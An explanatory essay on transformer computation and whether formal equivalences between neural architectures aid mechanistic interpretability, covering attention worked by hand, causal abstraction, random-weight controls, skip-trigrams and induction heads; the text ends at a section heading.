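# Do formal equivalences between neural architectures deepen mechanistic understanding?

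## What a transformer computes

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and outputs a prediction at every position. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

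Researchers have shown that a transformer, or part of one, computes the same thing as a system that is described quite differently, such as a graph network, an associative memory or an optimizer. A formal equivalence is a proof or derivation that two differently described computations give the same output, at least under stated conditions. These results are appealing partly because the second description might make a trained model easier to understand. The conditions often concern a part of the transformer that the proof leaves out, so it helps to know all the parts first.

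### From text to vectors

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, use the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", which splits into 36 characters or 7 words. Using characters as tokens makes sequences very long, while using whole words requires a huge vocabulary that still fails on new words, so language models use common word fragments. The language model gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are downloadable, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

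A transformer looks up each token's vector in a learned table called the embedding matrix. It needs a separate way to represent word order because the basic attention formula has no term for the distance between two tokens. Vaswani and colleagues added to each embedding a second vector built from sines and cosines of the token's position. Many newer models, including gpt-oss, instead account for position when attention compares tokens.

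The residual stream is a running vector for each token. It starts as $x_t$, the embedding of the token at position $t$, and each layer adds its output to it, so at any depth it equals $x_t$ plus the outputs of all the layers below. A layer can cancel earlier content only by adding the negative of that content. The stream has the same width $d$ at every layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use, has 12 layers and a width of 768 (*Beyond Importance*, 2026), while gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers and a width of 2,880.

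### Attention, worked by hand

Attention is the operation by which each token takes a weighted average of vectors computed from other tokens. One copy of the operation, with its own weights, is an attention head. The head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_t = W_K x_t, \qquad v_t = W_V x_t$$

It then compares queries with keys to set the weights, and averages the values. For the token at position $t$:

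$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t^\top k_s/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp\left(q_t^\top k_u/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, v_s$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query or key. The fraction is the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The condition $s \le t$ is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Programmers usually implement it by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax.

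The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is meant to help training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so wide heads produce large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into regions where its gradient almost vanishes, and scaled the scores down to counteract this.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Take three tokens, set $d = d_k = 2$, leave out normalization, and use these weights:

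$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Token | $x$ | query | key | value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |

The query of token 3 has dot products 2, −2 and 0 with the three keys. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 1.414, −1.414 and 0. The exponentials are 4.113, 0.243 and 1, which sum to 5.356, so the weights are 0.768, 0.045 and 0.187. The output for token 3 is

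$$0.768\,(1,0) + 0.045\,(0,2) + 0.187\,(1,2) = (0.955,\ 0.464)$$

Most of what the head adds at position 3 therefore comes from token 1. The mask removes token 3 from the sum for token 2. The two remaining scores, 1 and −2 before scaling, give weights of 0.893 and 0.107 and an output of (0.893, 0.214). Without the mask, token 3 would have had a weight of 0.178. Token 1 can attend only to itself, so its output is its own value, (1, 0).

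This calculation is nonlinear only in how it computes the attention weights. Once those weights are fixed, the output is a linear function of the values, and several of the rewritings start from that fact. Some also drop the softmax, which leaves a simpler operation called linear attention.

### The decoder block

A layer runs many heads in parallel, 8 in the original transformer and 64 in gpt-oss-120b. Each head works in a space much narrower than the stream, typically 64 or 128 dimensions, and a matrix $W_O$ maps its output back to width $d$. Vaswani and colleagues wrote this as joining the head outputs end to end and multiplying by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is equivalent to each head adding its own contribution to the stream.

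After attention comes the MLP, a feed-forward layer applied to each token separately. It expands the vector to a larger width (2,048 from 512 in the original model), applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry, and projects back down. With $H$ heads, one decoder block is

$$x'_t = x_t + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\, o_t^h$$

$$x''_t = x'_t + W_2\, \sigma\!\left(W_1\, \mathrm{Norm}(x'_t) + b_1\right) + b_2$$

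The heads compute their queries, keys and values from $\mathrm{Norm}(x_t)$, not from $x_t$ itself. Norm stands for layer normalization, which keeps the size of the numbers under control:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - m}{\sqrt{v}} + \beta$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the entries of $x$, the vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A cheaper variant, RMSNorm, skips the mean and the offset $\beta$. The original transformer normalized after each addition. GPT-2 and gpt-oss normalize before each sub-layer, as in the equations above, which leaves the stream itself a plain sum.

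Elhage and colleagues leave layer normalization out of their equations, as do Barez and colleagues. They justify this by arguing that, for any one input, it amounts to a rescaling plus fixed linear steps, which one can absorb into the neighbouring matrices. But the rescaling factor changes from input to input, so a derivation without normalization strictly describes a slightly different network.

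In gpt-oss-120b, the MLP layers hold 114.7 billion of the 116.8 billion parameters, and attention holds 0.96 billion, under one percent. Attention's share is larger for any single token, because each MLP layer is a set of 128 alternative networks, of which a router picks four. Processing one token uses about 5.1 billion parameters, and just under a fifth of those are in attention. By either count, a theorem about attention alone leaves out most of the weights, though it covers the only part of the block where information passes from one token to another.

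Current models also depart from the textbook formula in ways that can matter to a proof. Half of the attention layers in gpt-oss restrict each token to a window of 128 tokens. Each head also has a learned term in the denominator of its softmax, which lets the weights sum to less than one, so the result is not strictly an average. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classified 27 model releases from 2026 and found that 17 combine more than one kind of attention or memory layer, up from 9 of 25 in 2024 and 2025. In Qwen3.8-27B, three of every four layers replace softmax attention with a recurrent memory of fixed size. Other strong models, such as K2-Horizon, use full softmax attention throughout.

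### Pretraining and in-context learning

After the last block, the model normalizes each vector once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. This gives a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Pretraining is the process that sets the weights. An optimizer runs the model on large amounts of text and adjusts every matrix, by some version of gradient descent, to reduce the average of

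$$-\log p(\text{token}_{t+1} \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_t)$$

The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the token that comes next. Because of the causal mask, the output at position $t$ depends only on tokens up to $t$, so a single pass over a text produces a prediction to score at every position. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on trillions of tokens, using 2.1 million GPU-hours. The developers chose the architecture and the loss but did not specify the procedure that the trained matrices carry out.

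More of the rewritings address in-context learning than any other ability that came out of pretraining. A model learns in context when it improves at a task using examples in the prompt, with no change to its stored weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a prompt that pairs English words with French ones (the sea with *la mer*, the window with *la fenêtre*) and stops after "cheese"; a capable model continues with *fromage*. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI brought the effect to wide attention with GPT-3, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They compared prompts with an instruction and no examples, with one example, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 respectively. That gain was modest, but across 42 benchmarks, performance improved faster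 with model size when prompts had many examples than when they had none.

*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that in-context learning first appeared in general-purpose language models at around 100 billion parameters, but smaller models can learn in context too. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) produced the ability with a small synthetic dataset, both in transformers and in LSTMs, an older recurrent design without attention. Small models can therefore stand in for large ones in experiments, though the two may not work the same way internally.

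It is unclear what "learning" could consist of here, because the prompt changes none of the matrices in the equations above. The examples can influence the answer only through the keys and values that later tokens attend to.

### Finding the steps inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out which internal steps of a network cause its outputs. Elhage and colleagues compare it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. A researcher with access to a model can inspect every weight and every intermediate vector (an activation), but does not start with a description of what these numbers do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into breaking the network into parts, proposing a role for each part, and testing the proposal. Researchers often state the result as a circuit, a subset of the model's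 components and the connections between them that together produce some behavior.

The testing needs more than observation, because a vector inside the model may track the topic of a sentence without affecting the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore distinguishes evidence of association from evidence gained by intervention. In an intervention, researchers change an internal quantity while the model runs and record what happens to the output.

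The crudest version is ablation, which deletes a component's contribution. In the three-token example, setting the value vector of token 1 to zero while holding the attention weights fixed lowers the first coordinate of the output at token 3 from 0.955 to 0.187 and leaves the second at 0.464. Doing the same to token 2 lowers the second coordinate to 0.373 and leaves the first unchanged.

Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an activation with the one from another run instead of deleting it. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running a model on "the capital of France is", then overwriting one component's activation with its value from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer shifts from Paris toward Rome, that component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. The test cannot detect what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be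 a city. To compare components, researchers choose a number $m$, for example the logit of Paris minus the logit of Rome, and ask how much of the original behavior a patch from the clean run restores in the corrupted one:

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means full recovery. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists ways this number can be misleading. The patched vector may not fit its new context, putting the network in a state it would never reach on its own. Several circuits may produce the same behavior, in which case removing one shows little. The paper proposes combining patching with ablation, fresh sets of prompts, and control patches of unrelated activations.

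Unlike these interpretability experiments, which start with a trained model, a formal equivalence starts with the equations. Researchers have rewritten the transformer's equations as a sum of separate paths from input to output, as message passing on a graph, as retrieval from a Hopfield network (a classic model of associative memory), as weight matrices that store associations, and as kernel smoothing, a statistical method that predicts by averaging over similar cases. They have also rewritten the effect of a prompt as gradient descent on its examples, as a temporary change to the weights, and as an update to a recurrent network's running state.

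## How to tell an explanation from a relabeling

These rewritings start from equations that hold as exactly for a transformer with random weights as for a trained one. Some of the derivations therefore can't explain anything a model has learned. Others depend on assumptions or measurements that might not hold for a trained model, and these could be informative.

### Four strengths of equivalence

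An exact identity is an equivalence that holds for every setting of the weights. For example, joining the outputs of attention heads and multiplying by the output matrix gives the same result as adding each head's separate contribution. If two heads output 3 and 5 and the output matrix is (2, −1), the contributions are 6 and −5, and both methods give 1. No experiment could refute this identity, so it gives no information about which heads matter in GPT-2, but it does justify studying heads one at a time. An exact identity can also reveal a limit on every network of a given type. Attention sums over earlier tokens, and a sum does not depend on order, so shuffling the tokens before the last one does not change the output a single head gives the last token if the head has no position information.

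A restricted identity holds only after someone simplifies the architecture. Take the three tokens from the worked example and drop the softmax and the scaling, so that the raw dot products serve as weights. The output for token 3 becomes

$$2\,(1,0) - 2\,(0,2) + 0\,(1,2) = (2,\ -4)$$

The same numbers come out if one first adds up the outer products of values and keys, then applies the resulting matrix to the query:

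$$\left(\sum_{s \le 3} v_s k_s^\top\right) q_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second version uses a fixed-size memory instead of comparing against every earlier token. But with the softmax, the output was (0.955, 0.464), whose second coordinate has a different sign than it does without the softmax. The proof is about the simplified network, and only measurement can establish how much of the result carries over to a trained model with a softmax.

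Other proofs, called possibility constructions, keep the architecture and show that some choice of weights makes a transformer carry out a given algorithm. Suppose a head has to track how deeply brackets are nested. If $W_Q$ is zero, every score is 0 and the head attends equally to all tokens. Let the start marker have the value (1, 0), an opening bracket (0, 1) and a closing bracket (0, −1). After the start marker and the string "(()", the average of the four values is (1/4, 1/4), and the second entry divided by the first is 1, the current depth. Constructions like this refute claims that a transformer could never do something, but they don't show whether gradient descent ever reaches those weights.

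A fitted correspondence is a measured but unproven similarity between a trained model and another algorithm. It at least describes a trained model, but it can easily arise by accident. Suppose a model sees the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and answers 6 for the input 3. Least-squares regression through the origin gives the same answer, but so does a cruder rule that multiplies the input by the output-to-input ratio of the most recent pair. If the second pair were (2, 5), regression would give 7.2 and the ratio rule 7.5. Competent methods agree on many inputs, so a high similarity score means little unless the researchers chose prompts on which the candidate algorithms disagree.

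### Notational variants

Philosophers of science face a related problem in deciding when two theories differ only in notation. *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence* (Barrett and Halvorson, 2016) compares two formal answers, from the philosophers Clark Glymour and W. V. Quine. Glymour proposed definitional equivalence, which holds when each theory can define the other's vocabulary and the two theories, with those definitions added, have exactly the same models. For example, one textbook version of group theory has symbols for multiplication and the identity element $e$, while another has symbols for multiplication and inverses. The first can define the inverse of $x$ as the element whose product with $x$, in either order, is $e$. The second can define $e$ as the element that leaves every element unchanged under multiplication. With these definitions added, the two versions have the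 same models, so they are definitionally equivalent.

Quine's criterion requires a translation in only one direction, and Barrett and Halvorson show that this is too weak. Suppose exactly one thing exists according to each of two theories, but it is both $p$ and $q$ in the first theory and is only said to be $p$ in the second. Translating "$p$" as "$p$ and $q$" turns the second theory into the first, so the two are equivalent by Quine's criterion, even though the second leaves open whether the thing is $q$.

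The parallel is loose because a neural network is not a set of axioms, but the one-way mistake is tempting here too. A possibility construction translates an algorithm into transformer weights, but it doesn't translate trained weights back into an algorithm. In *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006), the philosopher Carl Craver drew the corresponding distinction for neuroscience between how-possibly models, which describe parts and activities that could produce a phenomenon, and how-actually models, which describe the ones that do.

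Agreement in predictions may not settle the matter either. Physicists can formulate Newtonian gravity with a force in flat space-time or with a curved space-time. In *Space-Time and Synonymy*, Spirtes and Glymour respond to David Zaret, who argued that the two formulations are intuitively synonymous and that a structural condition of Glymour's was therefore wrong. They disagree about which parts of a theory count as its content. This matters for interpretability because a formal equivalence usually guarantees only that the outputs match, while researchers want to know about the steps in between. In the example without a softmax, one description compares the query with three keys and the other applies a single matrix. Ablating "the second comparison" is natural under the three-key description but awkward under the single-matrix one.

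The opposite error is to treat a redescription as a debunking. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call this the redescription fallacy: arguing that a system cannot model some cognitive capacity merely because its operations can be described in lower-level terms, such as linear algebra or next-token prediction. They link it to in-principle claims that no evidence could disconfirm. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, agrees that this argument is too easy, though he is fairly skeptical of these models himself. By the same reasoning, a computer wouldn't do linear algebra because it only has logic gates, and a brain wouldn't think because it only has chemical reactions. Klein instead argues from invariants of the architecture, and the shuffling result above is a simple example. A proof that attention "is just" kernel smoothing therefore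 doesn't show that a model fails to reason, just as a proof that a layer could run gradient descent doesn't show that it actually runs it.

### Equivalent theories as guides to discovery

A relabeling can still be useful, as the physicist Richard Feynman explained in his 1965 Nobel lecture on his reformulation of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons. He said his method of summing over all the paths a particle could take was useful for guessing formulas, although "strictly it was not absolutely necessary". His picture of the positron as an electron moving backward in time was exactly equivalent to the older picture of a hole in a sea of negative-energy electrons. But the new methods were much faster. In one evening, Feynman solved a scattering problem that had taken another physicist, Slotnick, six months, and his answer covered cases that Slotnick's did not.

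Feynman argued that equivalent theories are "not psychologically identical" for someone trying to move beyond them, because they suggest different modifications. In *The Character of Physical Law* (1965) he wrote that any good theoretical physicist knows six or seven representations of the same physics. Equivalent descriptions of transformers could differ in a similar way. A researcher who thinks of attention as a memory might ask how many items it can hold before retrieval fails, a question the softmax formula alone doesn't suggest.

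This benefit is real but limited. Feynman also said he regretted that an enormous effort had ended in re-expressing what was already known, and he trusted his guesses only after checking them against earlier calculations. A relabeling that inspires a good experiment deserves some credit, but the evidence comes from the experiment. Analogies that lead nowhere tend to go unreported, so the successful ones probably make the method look better than it is.

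### Four tests

Each of the weaknesses above suggests a question to put to a claimed equivalence:

1. Does the claim exclude any possible network?
2. Does it fail on an untrained control, meaning the same measurement made on a model with random weights?
3. Does it predict a measurement that nobody had made?
4. Does it yield an intervention or a tool that works?

An exact identity fails the first test by definition, at least as a claim about one trained model rather than another. One of the results that treat a prompt as a temporary change to the weights is an exact identity. A claim can fail the test even when it comes from an elaborate experiment. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed this for causal abstraction, a method researchers use to decide whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. They apply activation patching to part of the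 network's internal state and check whether its output changes as the algorithm's output would if they changed the matching variable. To find that variable inside the network, they train an alignment map, an invertible function that rearranges the internal state into candidate variables.

Most researchers use linear alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function. Sutter and colleagues prove that without further restrictions on the map, any network that solves a task aligns perfectly with every algorithm for that task, and so counts as implementing all of them. The proof's main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can still produce every output.

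The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that it can be learned, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps on Pythia, a family of small open language models, and scored them on held-out examples. The task was to identify an indirect object. For example, after "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible enough map, models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly at every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to solve the task only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map gave near-perfect scores at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model. Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore makes the claim testable again, but it assumes that the network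 stores information linearly, and there is evidence that it stores some information nonlinearly.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for using an untrained model as a control. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and the standard analysis found voxels that predicted social emotions. The paper demonstrates a similar problem in a version of BERT, an older transformer, with fully random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple classifier trained on BERT's activations predicted the reviewers' sentiment with nontrivial accuracy. The model had learned nothing, but random matrices still pass along information about which words are in the sentence. The control takes little compute, because 20 random versions already allow a p-value as low as 1/21, which is below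 0.05. Researchers have also applied it to the claim that language models learn in context by gradient descent.

Researchers can't attribute a similarity to training if it persists after randomization. The similarity may still be real, reflecting the architecture or the embeddings. Other controls, such as randomizing a single block or using a partly trained checkpoint, can help determine which.

The last two tests guard against explanations composed to fit the known facts, because a new prediction or a proposed tool can fail. A tool may also work for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a benchmark of usefulness can also mislead when it lacks a baseline. Success on the fourth test therefore counts for more when the tool beats a simpler one that doesn't use the equivalence. An equivalence doesn't need to pass every test to be useful.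 The identity that separates the heads excludes no network, but researchers who ablate heads routinely rely on it.

### One behavior, many mechanisms

Even if a claim passes some of these tests, many other claims might pass them too. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied how much the mechanism behind a behavior can vary. They trained small transformers on bounded Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets up to a maximum depth. The textbook solution uses a stack to store the brackets still open, so a researcher might expect to find heads that attend to the most recent unclosed bracket.

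The theory starts from the fact that a pair of brackets that has already closed makes no difference to what may come next. Write $w_s = \exp(q^\top k_s/\sqrt{d_k})$, so that a head's output is $\sum_s w_s v_s / \sum_s w_s$. Now insert a closed pair, with opening bracket $a$ and closing bracket $b$. The direction of the output stays the same if

$$w_a v_a + w_b v_b = 0$$

because the pair adds nothing to the numerator and only enlarges the denominator. That makes the output shorter, and a normalization step can undo the shortening. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer whose first layer has recorded each bracket's type and depth must satisfy a balance condition of this kind to solve the task, and that approximate solutions must satisfy it approximately.

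The condition ties weights to values but barely constrains the weights alone. Values of 1 and −1 cancel when their weights are equal, and values of 1 and −3 cancel when their weights are 3 and 1. Both uniform and nearly random attention patterns can solve the task. A researcher who looked only at the patterns would conclude that the model had learned nothing about brackets.

Ordinary training produced similar variety. On the paper's measure, the attention patterns of trained models differed from one another by 2.20 to 2.27, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. The trained solutions also differed from previously published constructions, so those constructions showed how a model could do the task, not how trained models do it. Wen and colleagues prove that single weight matrices can also be uninformative. The balance condition is much more informative because it excludes most networks, including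 nearly all random ones. How far a trained model departed from the condition correlated with how well it handled strings longer than those in training, and penalizing departures during training improved performance on long strings.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check every candidate. In one that computed XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), they found 85 circuits that reproduced its behavior perfectly, each with about 536 valid readings as a set of logic gates. When they started instead from a candidate algorithm and tried to map it onto the network, they found 159 perfect mappings. They suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary, and compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has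 both a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation.

That comparison is only partly reassuring, because the two formulations of mechanics predict the same result for every experiment, whereas two circuits that explain the same behavior can predict different effects from ablating a particular neuron. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends richer interventions for this reason. It also points out that a researcher who believes in one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out.

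A tiny XOR network may exaggerate the problem, because many small circuits can compute so simple a function. Earlier studies gave different interpretations of networks that learn modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* finds that these networks converge to the same algorithmic and geometric solution across architectures, random seeds and training settings. So the range of solutions varies with the task, and researchers have to measure it case by case.

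Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two trained models share an interpretation without first describing it. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each model by changing components that its behavior does not depend on. They then measure how well a linear map can turn one model's internal representations into another's, and vice versa.

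In each of $n$ rounds, they check whether the first model is at least as close to its own variant as to the second model, then repeat the check with the roles reversed. Each "yes" adds 1 to a score $s$, and the result, which they call congruity, is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the models share an interpretation, a variant is no closer than the other model, so each check comes out "yes" about half the time, and $s/n$ and congruity are both near 1. If every check comes out "yes", $s/n$ is 2 and congruity is 0.

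Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They hand-coded six that decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Variants of the same program had high congruity. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting programs, so the measure also reflected the broader type of algorithm. On the indirect-object task, earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit and Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If these results hold up, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the interpretation to a large one. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, pursue the same goal with a measure computed from weights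 instead of activations.

The method still needs considerable prior knowledge. For the language models, Sun and Toneva made variants by altering components that earlier studies had placed outside the circuit, so any mistake in those studies would carry over. The comparison also detects only similarities that a linear map can capture. Their proofs imply that the method is less useful for vague interpretations. The implementations of a vague interpretation differ widely, so similar representations give only a weak guarantee that two interpretations match. At the extreme, an interpretation that specifies only a model's inputs and outputs fits every circuit that computes the same function.

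## Attention-only transformers as sums of paths

Because each attention head adds its own contribution to the residual stream, researchers can study heads one at a time. Elhage and colleagues extended this idea to whole models by multiplying out the layers, which turns the output into a sum with one term for each path from an input token to a prediction. Their models have at most two layers and no MLPs, and their equations omit normalization. For these models, the sum is exact for any weights and keeps the softmax. It doesn't extend to a full transformer, because an MLP applies a nonlinear function to the whole stream, and the result no longer splits into one term per path.

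### One layer

Let $e_s$ be a vector with a 1 at the vocabulary entry of token $s$ and zeros elsewhere, so that the token's embedding is $x_s = W_E e_s$. With $W_U$ as the unembedding matrix, a one-layer attention-only model computes

$$\text{logits}_t = W_U\Big(x_t + \sum_h W_O^h \sum_{s \le t} \alpha^h_{t,s}\, W_V^h x_s\Big)$$

Everything here except the attention weights $\alpha$ is linear, so the product expands into

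$$\text{logits}_t = W_U W_E\, e_t + \sum_h \sum_{s \le t} \alpha^h_{t,s}\, \big(W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\big)\, e_s$$

The first term, the direct path, depends only on the current token, so it can learn little more than which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

The matrix in brackets is the head's output-value circuit, which describes how attending to any token affects the logit of every possible next token. A second matrix, the query-key circuit $W_E^\top (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^h W_E$, gives the attention score between any two tokens before scaling and softmax.

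The three-token example shows how the sum breaks a prediction into parts. Let $W_O$ be the identity, and suppose a word's row in the unembedding matrix is (1, −1). At token 3, the direct path adds 0 to that word's logit, and attention to tokens 1, 2 and 3 adds 0.768, −0.091 and −0.187, for a total of 0.490.

Elhage and colleagues read the two circuits together as a table of skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "source … current → next", such as "Israel … K → nes", the start of "Knesset". Most of the large entries they found were for copying, where attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next. They measured copying using the eigenvalues of the output-value circuit. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but in a trained one-layer model, the eigenvalues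 of 10 of the 12 heads were clearly skewed positive.

The factored form also explains some errors. A head's attention score depends on the source token and the current token, while its effect on the output depends on the source token and the possible next token. If one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in trained weights.

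With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each expanded output-value circuit has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression, where no algorithmic mystery is left but there is too much for anyone to hold in their head.

### The dispute over skip-trigrams

Elhage and colleagues claimed that a one-layer attention-only model amounts to several sets of skip-trigrams plus a bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current one alone. Taken as a mathematical equivalence, this is false. Suppose that a model only ever sees four strings: "red cat: yes", "red dog: no", "blue cat: no" and "blue dog: yes". At the colon, a set of skip-trigrams can only add up one fixed number for each earlier word. Call these numbers $r$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, for red, blue, cat and dog, and let a positive total mean "yes".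 The task then requires

$$r + c > 0, \qquad b + d > 0, \qquad r + d < 0, \qquad b + c < 0$$

Adding the first two inequalities makes $r+b+c+d$ positive, and adding the last two makes it negative, so no set of skip-trigrams can do the task.

A one-layer transformer with two heads can answer "yes" after "red cat:" and "blue dog:" and "no" after "red dog:" and "blue cat:". At the colon, the first head has a scaled attention score of 10 for "blue", 5 for "cat" and "dog", and 0 for everything else. Attending to "cat" promotes "yes", attending to "dog" promotes "no", and attending to "blue" does nothing. After "red cat", the head puts a weight of 0.987 on "cat". After "blue cat", the score for "cat" is still 5, but its weight falls to 0.007 because "blue" dominates the softmax denominator. The first head therefore noticeably affects the output only when the string starts with "red". The second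 head gives the score of 10 to "red" instead of "blue" and reverses the effects of "cat" and "dog", so it produces the answers for the strings that start with "blue".

The denominator depends on the score of every token in the context, so longer patterns of any fixed length would not restore the equivalence either. This also makes a head's table harder to interpret. The table might be full of plausible noun associations from news articles that the head never uses in computer code, because there it attends to some programming keyword and writes nothing. The entries for the nouns alone would not show this.

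Defenders of the framework reply that skip-trigrams compete for attention. Each skip-trigram has a strength that others can suppress, just as a protein has a certain affinity for a binding site even if another protein with a higher affinity can block it. On this view, the paper treated only the heads as independent of one another, not the skip-trigrams within a head. Elhage and colleagues do mention in a footnote that the attention pattern depends on all the source tokens.

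The reply supports the path expansion, which contains the softmax weights and was never in doubt, but not the stronger claim that one can determine the model's behavior from its weights alone. The tables list effects a head could have. To find out which ones occur, one must also know which tokens appear together in real text.

### Two layers and the induction head

Second-layer heads read a stream that already includes the first layer's output. That output can affect their queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these effects Q-, K- and V-composition. V-composition makes two heads act as one "virtual" head that moves information in two hops. In the two-layer model they studied, ablating all the virtual heads made little difference. K-composition mattered much more. One first-layer head, which mostly attended to the previous token, influenced the keys of several second-layer heads.

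They named these second-layer heads induction heads. On the sequence A B C A, the two layers work together as follows:

1. In layer 1, the previous-token head at position 2 attends to position 1. It adds information about A to the stream of token B.
2. In layer 2, the induction head computes the key at position 2 from this stream, so the key reflects the token before B, which is A.
3. The query at position 4 comes from the current token, also A, and matches the key at position 2.
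4. The head attends to position 2, and its output-value circuit copies what it finds there, raising the logit of B.

If the previous-token head attends only to position $s-1$, the score between positions $t$ and $s$ gains the term

$$x_t^\top \big(W_Q^{(2)}\big)^\top W_K^{(2)}\, W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)}\, x_{s-1}$$

where the superscripts give the layer. This compares the current token with the token before $s$. Suppose that the embeddings are one-hot vectors and the four matrices multiply to 6 times the identity, with the scaling included. The scores at the four positions are then 0, 6, 0 and 0, and position 2 receives 0.993 of the attention. A standard one-layer model can't do this, because its key at position 2 depends only on B. Researchers have also read the matrices involved as stored associations.

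This account implies that induction heads should work even on meaningless text. Elhage and colleagues tested them on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current one. The account also requires two matrices, one for matching and one for copying, to have mostly positive eigenvalues, and both did in every induction head. The researchers had selected these heads for strong K-composition, but strong composition need not be positive, so the selection did not guarantee this result.

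They later found a bug in the code behind their composition diagram. The corrected diagram still showed the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The four steps above are therefore the minimal mechanism, and even this small model used a more complicated one.

### Testing the idea in larger models

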